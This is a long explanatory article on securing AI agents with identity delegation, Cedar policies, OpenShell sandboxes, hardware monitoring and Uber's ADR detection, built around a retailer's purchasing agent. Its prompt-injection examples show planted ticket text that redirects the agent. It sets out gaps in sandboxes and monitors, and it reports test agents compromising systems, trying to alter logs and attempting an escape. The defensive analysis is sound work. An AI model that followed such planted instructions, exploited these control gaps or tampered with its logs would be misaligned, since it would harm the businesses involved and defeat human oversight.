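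Shorter token lifetimes seem to add little delay. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarises a test that combined XAA with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. After an administrator removed a user's assignment to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about one second, and existing tokens expired in under five minutes. The extra exchanges added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took roughly 30 seconds. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, so these figures should be treated with some caution. They also come from a single setup, in which the tester could choose five-minute tokens on the Amazon side, whereas the retailer can't choose the lifetime of the logistics company's tokens.

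The draft also lacks rules for verifying what goes into its optional field for the actor, the agent working on Ana's behalf. Parecki and colleagues warn that the client application's identity is no substitute for the agent's. If the logistics company sees only the application's identity, two agents in that application may look the same, as they may with a shared SPIFFE identity. In the Amazon test, the access token named both the user and the agent, so implementers can fill this gap, but two vendors may do so differently.

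Each grant is valid for one recipient, so longer chains need more grants. If the ordering service has to call a haulage company on Ana's behalf, it can't forward the ID-JAG it received. It needs a new grant from an identity provider that the haulage company trusts. According to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, Uber has built a system that exchanges tokens at every step and carries the list of actors from the person to the tool, but this took an engineering organisation most companies will never have. That seems fair, though Okta sells an alternative to building such a system.

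Support for XAA is spreading beyond Okta. *Okta expands Cross App Access ecosystem to secure AI agent connections* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that more than 25 software makers had signed on by June 2026, including Atlassian, Slack and Anthropic's Claude. XAA is also an official extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. According to Okta's *Product Innovation* page, Okta for AI Agents has supported other vendors' XAA identity providers, such as Ping and Descope, since 13 November. Companies with different sign-in systems can therefore use Okta for AI Agents together, although the shared directory of agents is Okta's.

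### What Okta is building for OpenShell

Okta's unfinished contribution to the alliance is a reference implementation, a worked example for other developers to copy. According to Nvidia, it is meant to show how agents running in OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for restricting agents, can use XAA to connect to company applications.

XAA specifies the messages between the parties but not how a confined agent gets its token. OpenShell's existing method is to attach a "provider" for each service to the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent runs. A GitHub provider, for example, places a GitHub token in the sandbox. NVIDIA says that a sandbox receives credentials only for the services attached to it, that nobody can attach another provider while the sandbox is running, and that OpenShell deletes the credentials along with the sandbox.

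These rules limit which keys an agent holds, but a long-lived GitHub token grants the same rights no matter who the agent is working for. With XAA, the sandbox could use a token that is tied to Ana and expires within minutes. The example will then have to show how to renew that token during a long job, and preferably how to keep the model from accessing it.

OpenShell's gateway can already check a user's sign-in token on every request, according to Nvidia's access control documentation. This check controls who may use OpenShell, but it gives the logistics company no information. Nvidia has since added further controls on its own. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reported in September that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines OpenShell with controls on agents' identity and authority.

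### Cedar: writing the rules

Once the logistics company knows the agent and the person, its services need rules more precise than `orders.create`. Developers can write them in Amazon's Cedar. A service sends Cedar a request with four parts:

- The principal is whoever wants to act, such as the purchasing agent.
- The action is what it wants to do, such as read a ticket.
- The resource is what it wants to act on, such as ticket 4471.
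- The context holds other facts about the request, such as the time.

Cedar compares the request with every policy and returns "allow" or "deny". If any `forbid` policy matches, Cedar denies the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one `permit` policy matches and denies it if none does. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose the logistics company keeps support tickets about late deliveries, billing and damaged goods. The purchasing agent needs to read the late-delivery tickets at night, but it should never export customer data.

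```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
  action == Action::"readTicket",
  resource in TicketClass::"late-delivery"
)
when { context.hour < 6 };

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
  action == Action::"exportData",
  resource in DataClass::"customer-data"
);
```

Ticket 4471 concerns a late delivery and contains a customer's name and address, so it belongs to both groups. At 2 a.m. the agent makes two requests:

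| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `purchasing-agent` | `purchasing-agent` |
| Action | `readTicket` | `exportData` |
| Resource | Ticket 4471 | Ticket 4471 |
| Context | `hour` is 2 | `hour` is 2 |
| Does the `permit` match? | Yes | No, wrong action |
| Does the `forbid` match? | No, wrong action | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar would deny request B even without the `forbid`, because no policy permits exports. The `forbid` protects against later mistakes. If an administrator adds a `permit` for every action on late-delivery tickets, that policy will match request B, but the `forbid` will still block it.

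A `forbid` can fail quietly, though. When a policy causes an error, Cedar skips it and evaluates the others. Skipping a `permit` can only lead to fewer allowed requests, but skipping a `forbid` can allow a request it was meant to block. For example, a `forbid` that tests a field called `sensitivity` could cause an error on a ticket without that field. Cedar's validator catches this kind of mistake before deployment if developers give it a schema, which describes the types of data and their fields.

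### What automated analysis can prove

Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into logical formulas and use a solver to consider every request that fits the schema, whereas ordinary tests check only the requests that a developer thought of. Amazon kept the language small, without loops, partly to make this analysis possible.

An administrator could ask whether the purchasing agent can ever export anything in `customer-data`. The tools either prove that it can't or produce an example of a request that the policies would allow. They can also compare two versions of a policy set. If the schema has an action for deleting tickets, comparing the policies with and without the administrator's broad new `permit` would show that the agent could now delete late-delivery tickets. This comparison is a good check before each policy change, especially when a language model drafted the change.

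The proof covers only the policies and the schema. It can't show that an employee put ticket 4471 in the right group, or that the ticket service consults Cedar before returning data. Cedar only returns a decision, which the service has to enforce, although NVIDIA wrote that Cedar "enforces deterministic, verifiable boundaries". Amazon's AgentCore can enforce Cedar's decisions at a gateway, where it checks an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies before passing them on.

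The analysis also can't follow data from one request to the next. The agent might read ticket 4471, which is allowed, and then paste the customer's address into an order's notes, which may also be allowed. Cedar checks only one `readTicket` request and one `createOrder` request. The customer's data has left the ticket system without an `exportData` request, and the proof that the agent can't export it remains correct. Similarly, Cedar can compare tonight's spending with the $10,000 limit only if the service keeps a running total and includes it in the context.

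### asago: from written policy to controls

Someone has to turn written company policies into rules like these. Red Hat founded asago (AI Safety And Governance Orchestration) to automate much of that work. NVIDIA described it as mapping governance requirements directly to what agents may do at runtime. Red Hat describes it more modestly, focusing more on risks, tests and guardrails than on permissions.

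A company's handbook might include a rule that agents must not reveal customers' addresses. In Red Hat's published design for asago, a component called the policy mapper reads the handbook and matches the rule to an entry in IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. Another component writes test scenarios for the particular agent, such as a ticket with a planted instruction to send an address elsewhere. asago runs the tests through existing tools. If the agent fails, asago recommends a fix and tests again. Red Hat expects the recommendations to cover guardrails first and other components later. It has not described asago writing Cedar policies or XAA rules.

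The last planned stage turns the chosen controls into configuration files for systems such as Kubernetes, which runs containers. Red Hat also plans an audit trail that connects each clause of a policy to its tests and controls, which would help a reviewer see why a guardrail exists. But if the policy mapper misreads a clause, the error carries into every later stage, and a tidy audit trail could make it harder to notice, so a person who knows the policy still needs to check the mapping.

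So far developers can try the policy mapper and midojo, a framework that tests how agents respond to planted instructions. Red Hat hopes to cut the time needed to deploy an agent from months to days.

### Agent Guard: supplying secrets

Many services still accept only an API key, a password for software. Agent Guard, which Palo Alto Networks contributed, fetches these keys for an agent from a secrets vault, so developers don't have to write them into the code. CyberArk released the tool before the alliance existed, and Palo Alto Networks has since bought CyberArk. CyberArk's *Agent Guard* page lists Amazon's and CyberArk's vaults among those the tool supports. A companion tool, Agent Watch, records what agents do.

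Agent Guard makes keys easier to replace and less likely to end up in a public repository, but it doesn't narrow what a key allows. If the key for the stock database also permits deleting records, the agent can delete them. The agent also needs another credential to open the vault, which is the "credential zero" problem again.

CyberArk's *Secure AI Agents* says Agent Guard supplies the keys as environment variables, which are settings a program can read while it runs. This creates another risk if the harness lets the model run shell commands in the same environment, because a planted instruction could make the model print the keys. Red Hat calls keeping credentials out of the agent's execution context "a hard requirement" for production use. Separating the planner from the component that uses credentials, as Bu suggested, would also help.

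The four contributions are at very different stages:

| Contribution | Maturity | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| XAA | IETF working group draft, dated May 2026. Okta sells products that use it, but was still developing the OpenShell example in August | Open protocol, with commercial products |
| Cedar | In production. Amazon released the code in 2023 and uses Cedar in its own cloud services | Apache 2.0 |
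| asago | In formation, with early components to try | Apache 2.0 |
| Agent Guard | Downloadable, with a version number below 1.0 | Open source |

### The confused deputy

The main weakness of these permission controls is that an agent can misuse permissions it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, described this problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to write its output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's wish.

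A language model is prone to the confused deputy problem because it takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in ticket 4471 that tells the agent to copy customers' addresses into the notes of its next order, where a subcontractor can read them. Ana did ask for an order, so the XAA token is genuine. Cedar allows both actions because the agent has permission to read the ticket and write order notes.

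Permission intersection would have stopped Hardy's user, who had no right to change the billing records. It offers little protection here if Ana can read tickets and write order notes herself, because the attacker is using her authority as well as the agent's.

Narrower permissions help more. The retailer could split the job between two agents. One would read tickets and return only the number of missing crates for each store, and the other would place orders without access to tickets. A planted sentence could still distort the number, but no address could pass between the agents as long as the software between them accepts only numbers. The split makes the system somewhat less flexible, for instance when a ticket contains a useful detail that has no field.

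Permissions can also be tied to a task. The agent might get permission to order up to 400 crates of water for store 12 until 3 a.m., instead of a standing right to order. XAA's structured details could carry this permission and Cedar could check orders against it, so the planted sentence could no longer make the agent order 50 generators. Somebody still has to work out the right limits from Ana's request, and should do so before the agent reads any untrusted text, or the attacker may influence the limits too.

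Researchers have tested both kinds of restriction on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and encounter text planted to divert them. In the April 2025 version of *Progent*, Shi and colleagues checked every tool call against rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. This fairly simple control cut the share of successful attacks from about 41% to about 2%, although an attacker who knows the rules could aim for actions that they allow.

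*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that controls the flow of data that Cedar misses. One model plans the work from the user's request alone. A separate model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. The software around them records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every tool call. In the example, it could refuse to put anything from a customer ticket into an order note. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

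A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a purchasing agent, since a person can finish its failed tasks in the morning. But the retailer would have to write the rules about which data may go where, and those rules would protect the data only while the retailer's own software controls it. Once an order reaches Amazon's cloud, the record of where each word came from stays in Azure unless both companies agree on a way to send it.

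## Harnesses and runtimes: limiting a running agent

Cedar's rules need other software to enforce them, and where that software runs matters. Suppose the retailer wants its purchasing agent to contact only the logistics company. It could put that instruction in the agent's prompt, or it could run the agent in an environment with no network route to any other address.

The model will usually follow the prompt, but a sentence planted in a stock record can lead it to do something else. A network limit only compares the destination with a list, so nothing in the record can change the result. The limit is also easier to test, because one successful request to an address not on the list proves that something is wrong.

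Limits outside the model also fail, as they did in OpenAI's July test, but for different reasons. An engineer can leave a flaw in the software or allow an address that should be blocked. A limit also covers only what the software can measure, so a list of allowed addresses can't stop a foolish order. To prevent those, the retailer still relies on the model's instructions and on checks at the ordering service.

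### NOOA: an agent written as ordinary code

NVIDIA said on its developer forum that one of its first contributions to the alliance was a harness called NVIDIA Object-Oriented Agents (NOOA). *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler et al., 2026) explains that developers usually scatter an agent across prompt templates, tool descriptions, configuration files and workflow graphs. In NOOA, the whole agent is one Python class, a unit of code that holds data together with the functions that use it (called methods).

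A small version of the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
class Order(BaseModel):
    product: str
    crates: int = Field(ge=1, le=500)

class PurchasingAgent(Agent):
    """You prepare stock orders for a chain of shops."""
    stock: StockRecords

    def crates_needed(self, product: str) -> int:
        return max(0, self.stock.target(product) - self.stock.count(product))

    @strategy(PredictStrategy())
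    async def draft_order(self, product: str, notes: str) -> Order:
        """Draft tonight's order, using the delivery notes."""
        ...
```

The first method, `crates_needed`, is ordinary code. If the target is 600 crates of water and the shops have 200, it returns 400 every time. The second, `draft_order`, has three dots in place of code. When the program calls it, NOOA sends the model the method's name, inputs and description, and the model supplies the answer. The harness checks that answer against the definition of `Order`. A draft for 5,000 crates exceeds the limit of 500, so the harness sends the model an error message and lets it try again.

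NOOA has two built-in ways to complete such a method. With Predict, used here, the model returns a single value. With CodeAct, the default, it writes Python code, reads the output and continues until it returns a valid result. CodeAct suits bigger jobs, such as processing a table of several million stock records. The model receives only a short preview of the table and writes code to process the rest, so the whole table never has to fit into its context.

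The retailer can add ordinary code to check the model's work. Its program might call `draft_order`, compare the draft with `crates_needed`, and send the order only if the two agree. A developer can test this comparison without a model by feeding it a draft for 450 crates and confirming that the program refuses it. The prompt sits in the same file as the code, so a reviewer can see changes to both in one place. The model's answers still vary, so testing them means running the same case many times and counting the failures.

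The comparison protects the retailer more under Predict than under CodeAct, because Predict only lets the model return a draft. With CodeAct, the model's code can use the agent object directly, including any connection to the ordering service stored there. A developer who needs a firm limit should therefore enforce it in a separate process or at the ordering service itself.

NOOA also traces every model call, method call and piece of code it runs, along with which call started which. If the agent orders the wrong product, the trace might show that the mistake began with a misread delivery note. But according to NVIDIA's documentation for the package, NOOA silently disables tracing when its trace viewer isn't running, so a job the retailer ran last night may have left no trace.

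### What Nvidia measured

Furgale and colleagues first checked whether current models can use the interface. They ran 88 short tests five times on each of ten models, and the models passed 4,309 of the 4,400 runs, or 97.9%. Most of the failures came from six harder tests, where the pass rate was 84.7%. Large models passed 93.9% of those runs and small ones 70.8%. The hardest test asked a model to process a batch of items while keeping track of each one, and 62% of runs passed. A nightly order for dozens of shops is similar work, so a retailer considering a small, cheap model should first test it on such a task.

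The paper also compares NOOA with two other open harnesses, OpenCode and PI, using the same models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks on a command line. These are the pass rates at the highest reasoning setting tested for each model:

| Benchmark and model | NOOA | OpenCode | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
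| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 52.8% | 75.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | 43.8% | 58.4% |

NOOA comes first in three rows and PI in one. On SWE-bench Verified, NOOA scored highest of the three open harnesses but below OpenAI's own harness, Codex, which scored 88.7%. The model is the same within each row, so the gaps support the Linux Foundation's view that the harness shapes what an agent does.

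Part of the difference comes from how a harness determines that the work is finished. OpenCode stops whenever the model replies without calling a tool, and 77% of its failed GPT-5.5 runs on Terminal-Bench ended within ten steps. The NOOA agent has to return a structured result with the cause of the problem, supporting evidence and a command to verify the fix, which makes it harder to stop early with a vague "done". But checking that the evidence field is filled in is much weaker than checking that the evidence is true.

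The largest effect was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in OpenAI's July test, scored 13.3% when the benchmark's organisers ran it on its own. Inside a NOOA agent with long-term memory and a page of instructions, it scored 85.1% on the same 25 games. Furgale and colleagues caution that the two runs had different budgets, so the comparison is only indicative.

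All these results measure how much work the agent gets done. The paper's closest thing to a safety result is an audit of the game-playing agents. These agents ran inside several layers of isolation, including a locked-down worker process for each piece of model-written code and a block on network access. The audit made 18 passes over the live run and found no internet traffic, no forbidden reading of game files, and one escape attempt, which NOOA's own code check had blocked. This is encouraging, but Nvidia ran the audit itself, and the agents were playing games rather than reading text from an attacker.

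### Why generated code needs isolation

In the package's safety note, NVIDIA calls NOOA research software and warns that model-written code may send private data to places the operator doesn't control, delete files or alter its environment. NOOA inspects the code before running it and rejects certain operations. These checks catch common mistakes and keep the agent from freezing, but they are "not a containment boundary" and can't reliably stop code that attempts to escape.

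The weakness arises because NOOA runs the model's code inside the agent's own process, so that the code can work on large objects without copying them. That code may be able to reach anything the process can. The operator therefore has to isolate the whole process in a container, a virtual machine or a runtime such as OpenShell, which is the deployment Furgale and colleagues prefer.

They argue that any harness with a shell tool has the same problem, because shell commands are no safer than Python running in the agent's process. This matters for the alliance's other open harnesses, such as Amazon's Strands Agents and SpaceXAI's Grok Build. Strands Agents is a toolkit for building agents, published under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and change the code. Grok Build is a coding agent. Outsiders can read an open harness's code to check which tools it gives the model and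 when it requires a person's approval, but publishing the code doesn't isolate the agent that runs on it.

NOOA also has an Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can install it today, though Nvidia describes it as a research project, which fits its version number, 0.0.12.

### The policy around the purchasing agent

OpenShell, Nvidia's open source runtime, gives each agent's sandbox a supervisor that allows or blocks outgoing requests. A gateway manages many sandboxes and sends them their policies. According to Nvidia, OpenShell works with open or closed models and the operator's choice of harness, in the cloud or on the operator's own machines. The retailer could therefore run its NOOA agent in an OpenShell sandbox in Azure.

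An administrator sets the limits in a policy file. For the purchasing agent, it might look roughly like this:

```
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/sandbox/orders, /tmp]
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
network_policies:
  ordering:
    endpoints:
      - host: orders.logistics.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
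        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: /orders }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

The agent can read the system's programs and settings, and write only to its orders folder and a temporary folder. It cannot access any other path. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits, so they also apply to any code the model writes and any program that code starts. The process section prevents the agent from running as an administrator, and OpenShell automatically blocks a list of system calls that programs could use to spy on other processes or break out of a container.

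File and process limits are fixed when the sandbox starts. To change them, the administrator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. Network rules and credentials can change while the agent is running, which is convenient for long jobs but also means that somebody can loosen the agent's limits during a job.

### One order passes through OpenShell

At 2 a.m. the model proposes an order for 400 crates of water, and the harness tries to send it to the logistics company. The sequence below follows NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* but omits some technical checks.

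1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet. If it runs in Docker, for example, the container's networking is off, and the request can only go through a private channel to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor identifies the program that opened the connection. It also compares the program's digital fingerprint with the one it recorded at first use, and refuses the connection if somebody has since replaced the program.
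3. It looks for a policy entry that matches the program, the host and the port. Here `python3` may contact `orders.logistics.example` on port 443. If no entry matched, the supervisor would block the request and show it to an operator.
4. The supervisor's proxy looks up the host's numeric address and refuses certain internal ones. These include the address where a cloud machine can fetch its own credentials.
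5. The proxy decrypts the request and reads its method and path. `POST /orders` matches the rule. A request to delete an order would get an error.
6. The proxy replaces a placeholder in the request with the real credential, encrypts the request again and sends it on.

The placeholder in the last step improves on OpenShell's older arrangement, which put the real token in the sandbox. NVIDIA says that in version 0.1.7 the agent holds only the placeholder, and that operators can attach, replace or revoke credentials during a job. If a planted instruction makes the model print its credential, it prints the placeholder, which is useless outside the sandbox. This comes close to meeting the request by Kasselman and colleagues and by Red Hat to keep credentials away from the model.

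Nvidia also appears to have moved the supervisor further from the agent. According to its June documentation, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox workload and started the agent as a restricted child process. In the current design, a separate runtime in the sandbox sends connection requests to the supervisor over an authenticated channel. A fault in the agent's environment should therefore be less likely to reach the supervisor, which makes the decisions.

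None of the six steps checks the number of crates, so OpenShell would allow an order for 4,000 crates as well as one for 400. Both are `POST /orders` requests to the same host. The agent can also use a credential it can't see by sending any request the policy permits, so the confused deputy problem remains. The retailer needs OpenShell to limit where the agent can send requests, and something like Cedar or the ordering service's own checks to limit what it can order.

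The program check is also coarse, because it identifies `python3` but not the script Python is running. NOOA runs the model's code in the same Python process as the agent, so OpenShell gives both the same network access. The retailer could narrow that access by putting the ordering code in a separate program and naming only that program in the policy.

### Where OpenShell's limits fall short

Several of OpenShell's defaults are more permissive than a new user might expect. The most important is that request rules start in audit mode, where the proxy logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. Without the line `enforcement: enforce`, the purchasing agent could delete an order even if the rules forbid it, and the retailer would learn about it from the log. Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode to find out what the agent needs, then switching to enforcement once the rules are right.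 This is sensible for a trial, as long as someone remembers to make the switch.

Leaving out `protocol: rest` is worse, because the proxy then checks only the program, host and port, and the agent can send any request to that host. An administrator who sees the hostname in the policy could easily believe that the rules listed under it apply.

OpenShell always applies a basic set of file restrictions, and the sandbox won't start without them. By default, if it can't apply some of the administrator's additional restrictions, it skips them, reports a high-severity finding and continues. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start. The stricter setting seems better for a nightly job that nobody watches, since a missing order is easier to notice than an exposed folder.

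On Kubernetes, OpenShell depends on the cluster's network software to block direct connections. If the cluster accepts the blocking rule but doesn't enforce it, one of the barriers is missing, so operators have to verify enforcement themselves. An optional protection gives a process that escapes its container fewer rights on the host, but Nvidia hasn't verified that it works with Nvidia graphics chips.

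Human approval introduces a different weakness. When OpenShell's supervisor blocks a new address, an operator may approve it, so a manipulated agent may gain access by asking for an address that sounds harmless. NVIDIA writes that model output can't influence enforcement because OpenShell makes its decisions outside the agent's process, but this is true only of the check itself, not of the operator's decision. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. If no operator is available, the request stays blocked.

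*NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Salesforce has connected these requests to Slack, where people can review and answer them. This should speed up approvals, though a person who gets forty of these messages a day may stop reading them closely.

For larger changes, the administrator could use OpenShell's policy prover to check, for example, whether any combination of rules and attached services lets the purchasing agent delete orders. The prover works much like Cedar's analysis tools and, like them, checks the policy but not the software that applies it.

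A lost connection can also delay a policy change. According to the June documentation, a supervisor that can't refresh its settings from the gateway keeps the last ones that worked. The agent's limits therefore stay in place during an outage, but if an administrator removes the logistics company's address from the policy during that time, the agent can probably keep contacting it until the connection returns.

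### When OpenShell meets mutual TLS

OpenShell is also hard to combine with the identity system that HPE brought to the alliance. To read a request, the proxy has to end the agent's encrypted connection and start a new one to the service. But the logistics company's stock database is set up for mutual TLS with the purchasing agent itself.

Nvidia tells operators to turn off decryption for services that require the client's own certificate. The proxy still checks the program, host and port, but it can no longer detect whether the agent is reading stock records or changing them, and it can't replace a placeholder with a credential. The retailer has to choose between giving the database strong proof of the caller's identity and inspecting the agent's requests in detail at the proxy.

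It could get some of both by exchanging the SPIFFE document for a short-lived token, as Kasselman and colleagues propose, and having the proxy insert the token. That brings back the risk of stolen tokens, unless the two companies also tie the token to a key. A simpler choice is to keep mutual TLS and let the logistics company give `purchasing-agent` read-only access. That works well if the retailer trusts the logistics company to write the rule correctly.

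### Scanners and filters on top

OpenShell limits what a tool can reach, but it doesn't check whether the tool is malicious. If a developer gives the purchasing agent a plugin that quietly alters delivery addresses, every order can still go to the approved host. Cisco's DefenseClaw, an open source project built to work with OpenShell, adds that check by scanning plugins, agent skills and tool servers before the agent uses them and inspecting the agent's messages while it runs. It also lets an operator block a component that looks dangerous.

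The combination makes sense because a scanner can detect suspicious content that a network rule doesn't cover, and the network rule still applies if the scanner misses something. However, DefenseClaw's verdicts are estimates, so a plugin that passes a scan may still be unsafe.

The same goes for guardrails that filter text. NeMo Guardrails is Nvidia's open source toolkit for adding checks to what an agent receives, what it writes and which tools it calls. Mistral's Shieldstral is a broadly similar filter. These filters can catch things that can't be expressed in OpenShell, such as an abusive message to a supplier, but they can also let harmful text through or block harmless text.

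Even a low error rate can cause trouble when harmful cases are rare. Suppose the purchasing agent reads 10,000 records a month, ten of which contain planted instructions, and a filter catches 95% of those ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each month, the filter would flag nine or ten real attacks and about 100 harmless records, and it would miss roughly one attack every two months. If staff have to review each flag, more than nine in ten of the flags they review will be false alarms.

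Those figures are invented, but false alarms do happen. In July, commercial providers' guardrails blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators to analyse the attack commands. The retailer could make mistakes less harmful by using a filter to decide which orders a person should review, and leaving the firm limits to OpenShell and the ordering service. Those limits would still apply to an attack the filter missed, because they don't depend on recognising it.

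### The Open Agent Safety Platform

OpenShell enforces all its limits in software, much of which runs on the same server as the agent. An attacker who controls that server's kernel could switch off the file restrictions and might also interfere with the supervisor. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with an optional hardware monitor called Sentry.

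Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4, a data processing unit, which is a small computer with its own processor that handles a server's network traffic. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry governs the agent's requests for access, monitors its activity and contains threats. Mascellino reported that the requests can involve data, tools, programming interfaces and other services. Because the agent runs on a separate processor, taking over the server shouldn't be enough to turn Sentry off.

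A monitor in this position can easily observe which addresses a server contacts, when, and how much data it sends. If the purchasing agent normally sends a few kilobytes to one ordering service and suddenly uploads ten gigabytes to an unknown host, the change should be obvious. Reading encrypted requests is harder because the monitor needs the keys or access to the data before encryption. Monitoring at this level also cannot establish whether Ana wanted 400 crates or 40.

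Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, and Mascellino both attribute to Nvidia the claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds. How often Sentry detects a misbehaving agent, and how often it stops a harmless one, probably matter more than its speed. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Quarantine within milliseconds would have shortened that incident only if something had triggered it.

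The two halves of the platform depend on Nvidia to very different degrees:

| | OpenShell | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Open source software | Monitoring and enforcement on separate hardware |
| Nvidia equipment | Not required for the basic sandbox | Requires BlueField-4 |
| Where it acts | In the sandbox and its supervisor | On the server's data processing unit |
| If the server's kernel is compromised | Its kernel-level limits can fail | Designed to keep working |

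Nvidia says that OpenShell can be extended to computing platforms from Arm and Intel. Sentry would be harder for the retailer to use, because it rents its machines in Azure and can't install a card in Microsoft's servers. It would need Microsoft to offer machines with BlueField-4 and give customers some control over Sentry. Nvidia lists Microsoft, Anthropic, SAP and Salesforce among more than 100 organisations working with the platform, but that doesn't mean any of them sells such a service.

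The platform is Nvidia's, separate from the alliance, which had passed to the Linux Foundation nearly four weeks before the launch. Working with the platform doesn't make a company an alliance member. The two still overlap, because Nvidia recommends OpenShell for running NOOA, and Okta's planned example for the alliance uses OpenShell to connect agents through Cross App Access.

NVIDIA (2026) presents the platform as a reference design for monitoring agents, and in October NVIDIA (2026) published a reference architecture for running OpenShell at scale. These partly provide the worked design that Campus Technology found the alliance lacked in July. They cover how one organisation confines its own agents. This is the easier part of the retailer's problem, because quarantining the purchasing agent doesn't cancel an order that the logistics company has already accepted.

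## Logs, detection and recovery

Suppose Ana comes in at nine and finds that the purchasing agent ordered 4,000 crates of water overnight instead of 400. The ordering service's log might contain one line about it:

```
02:07:14  spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent  POST /orders  201
```

The line shows which workload sent the request, when, what kind of request it was, and that the service accepted it (201 means "created"). For an ordinary script this is often enough, because an engineer can read the code to find out where the 4,000 came from. The agent's code doesn't explain the number, because it depends on what the model read and wrote at 2 a.m., and running the model again may produce a different one.

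A causal record keeps that material and links each step to the one before:

| Step | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Prepare tonight's water order for store 12 |
| Text read | Ticket 4471, with a planted sentence giving a new minimum order of 4,000 crates |
| Reasoning | The model notes the new minimum and raises the order |
| Tool call | `create_order`, 4,000 crates |
| Outcome | The service accepted the order |

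The retailer can now trace the mistake to the ticket and search for other jobs that read it. Elastic, which sells search and security software, says investigators also need to know whether a person typed a command or a model generated it after reading a poisoned file. The model's own account of its reasoning is the least reliable part of the record, because it may omit what influenced the answer.

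### How Uber's ADR rebuilds a session

Uber built Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) to collect such records, mainly from the machines where its employees run coding agents. Most large companies already have endpoint detection tools, which record files, processes and network connections. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes what these tools miss. For example, an employee asks an agent to summarise a ticket, but the agent also reads the keys that give access to other machines and then sends a web request. Developers' machines open files and connections all day, so this activity looks suspicious only when compared with the employee's request.

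Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code store their history in local databases and log files. Once an hour, the ADR Sensor reads these files, groups the entries by session, and puts the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results in order. It adds a list of installed packages and the settings of the machine's MCP tool servers. Each run takes about 0.18 seconds. The Sensor then sends the sessions to a central system for analysis.

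Li and colleagues also considered a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents, models and tools. It would be easier to build, but it requires changes to the agent programs, doesn't work with streamed responses and misses the context on the machine. Reading local files avoids these problems but adds a delay of up to an hour. The delay may also give an agent with shell access time to edit its own history before the Sensor collects it. This is a realistic worry because some of OpenAI's test agents tried to alter logs in July.

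The records are sensitive because they contain whatever employees typed. Uber removes secrets where it can, keeps the records for 13 months and lets only security staff read them.

### Two tiers of analysis

In ADR's first tier, a language model screens every session and flags any that aren't clearly harmless. A reasoning agent then investigates the flagged sessions. It can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policies. In the published tests, GPT-4o screened the sessions and Claude Sonnet 4 investigated them.

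Uber tested ADR on ADR-Bench, its own set of 302 agent tasks, of which 42 were attacks. ADR caught 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors each caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. On AgentDojo, which Uber didn't write, ADR caught all 38 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 55 harmless tasks.

The screening saves money but misses some attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and investigated every task in depth, ADR caught about 80% of the attacks but cost 29% more and raised two false alarms. ADR also caught only one of five attacks that abused an agent's permissions, the category closest to the confused deputy. Five is a small sample, but the result makes sense because an agent misusing its legitimate access looks much like one doing its job.

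The paper describes a deployment at Uber covering about 7,200 machines and 10,000 sessions a day. Of the alerts that human analysts reviewed, 34% were genuine, 49% were false, and 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers. Exposed credentials were the most common genuine finding, but the credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a simple pattern check that blocks a prompt containing a secret before the agent receives it. The check flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real.

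NVIDIA reported that by August, ADR was handling more than 200,000 sessions a day across 30,000 endpoints. The detection and false-alarm figures come from the benchmarks and the smaller deployment, so they may not hold at the new scale.

### False alarms at 200,000 sessions a day

This example assumes that ADR wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and that 20 of the day's 200,000 sessions contain an attack. Neither the 0.1% nor the 20 comes from Uber. The example also assumes that ADR catches 67% of attacks, as it did on ADR-Bench.

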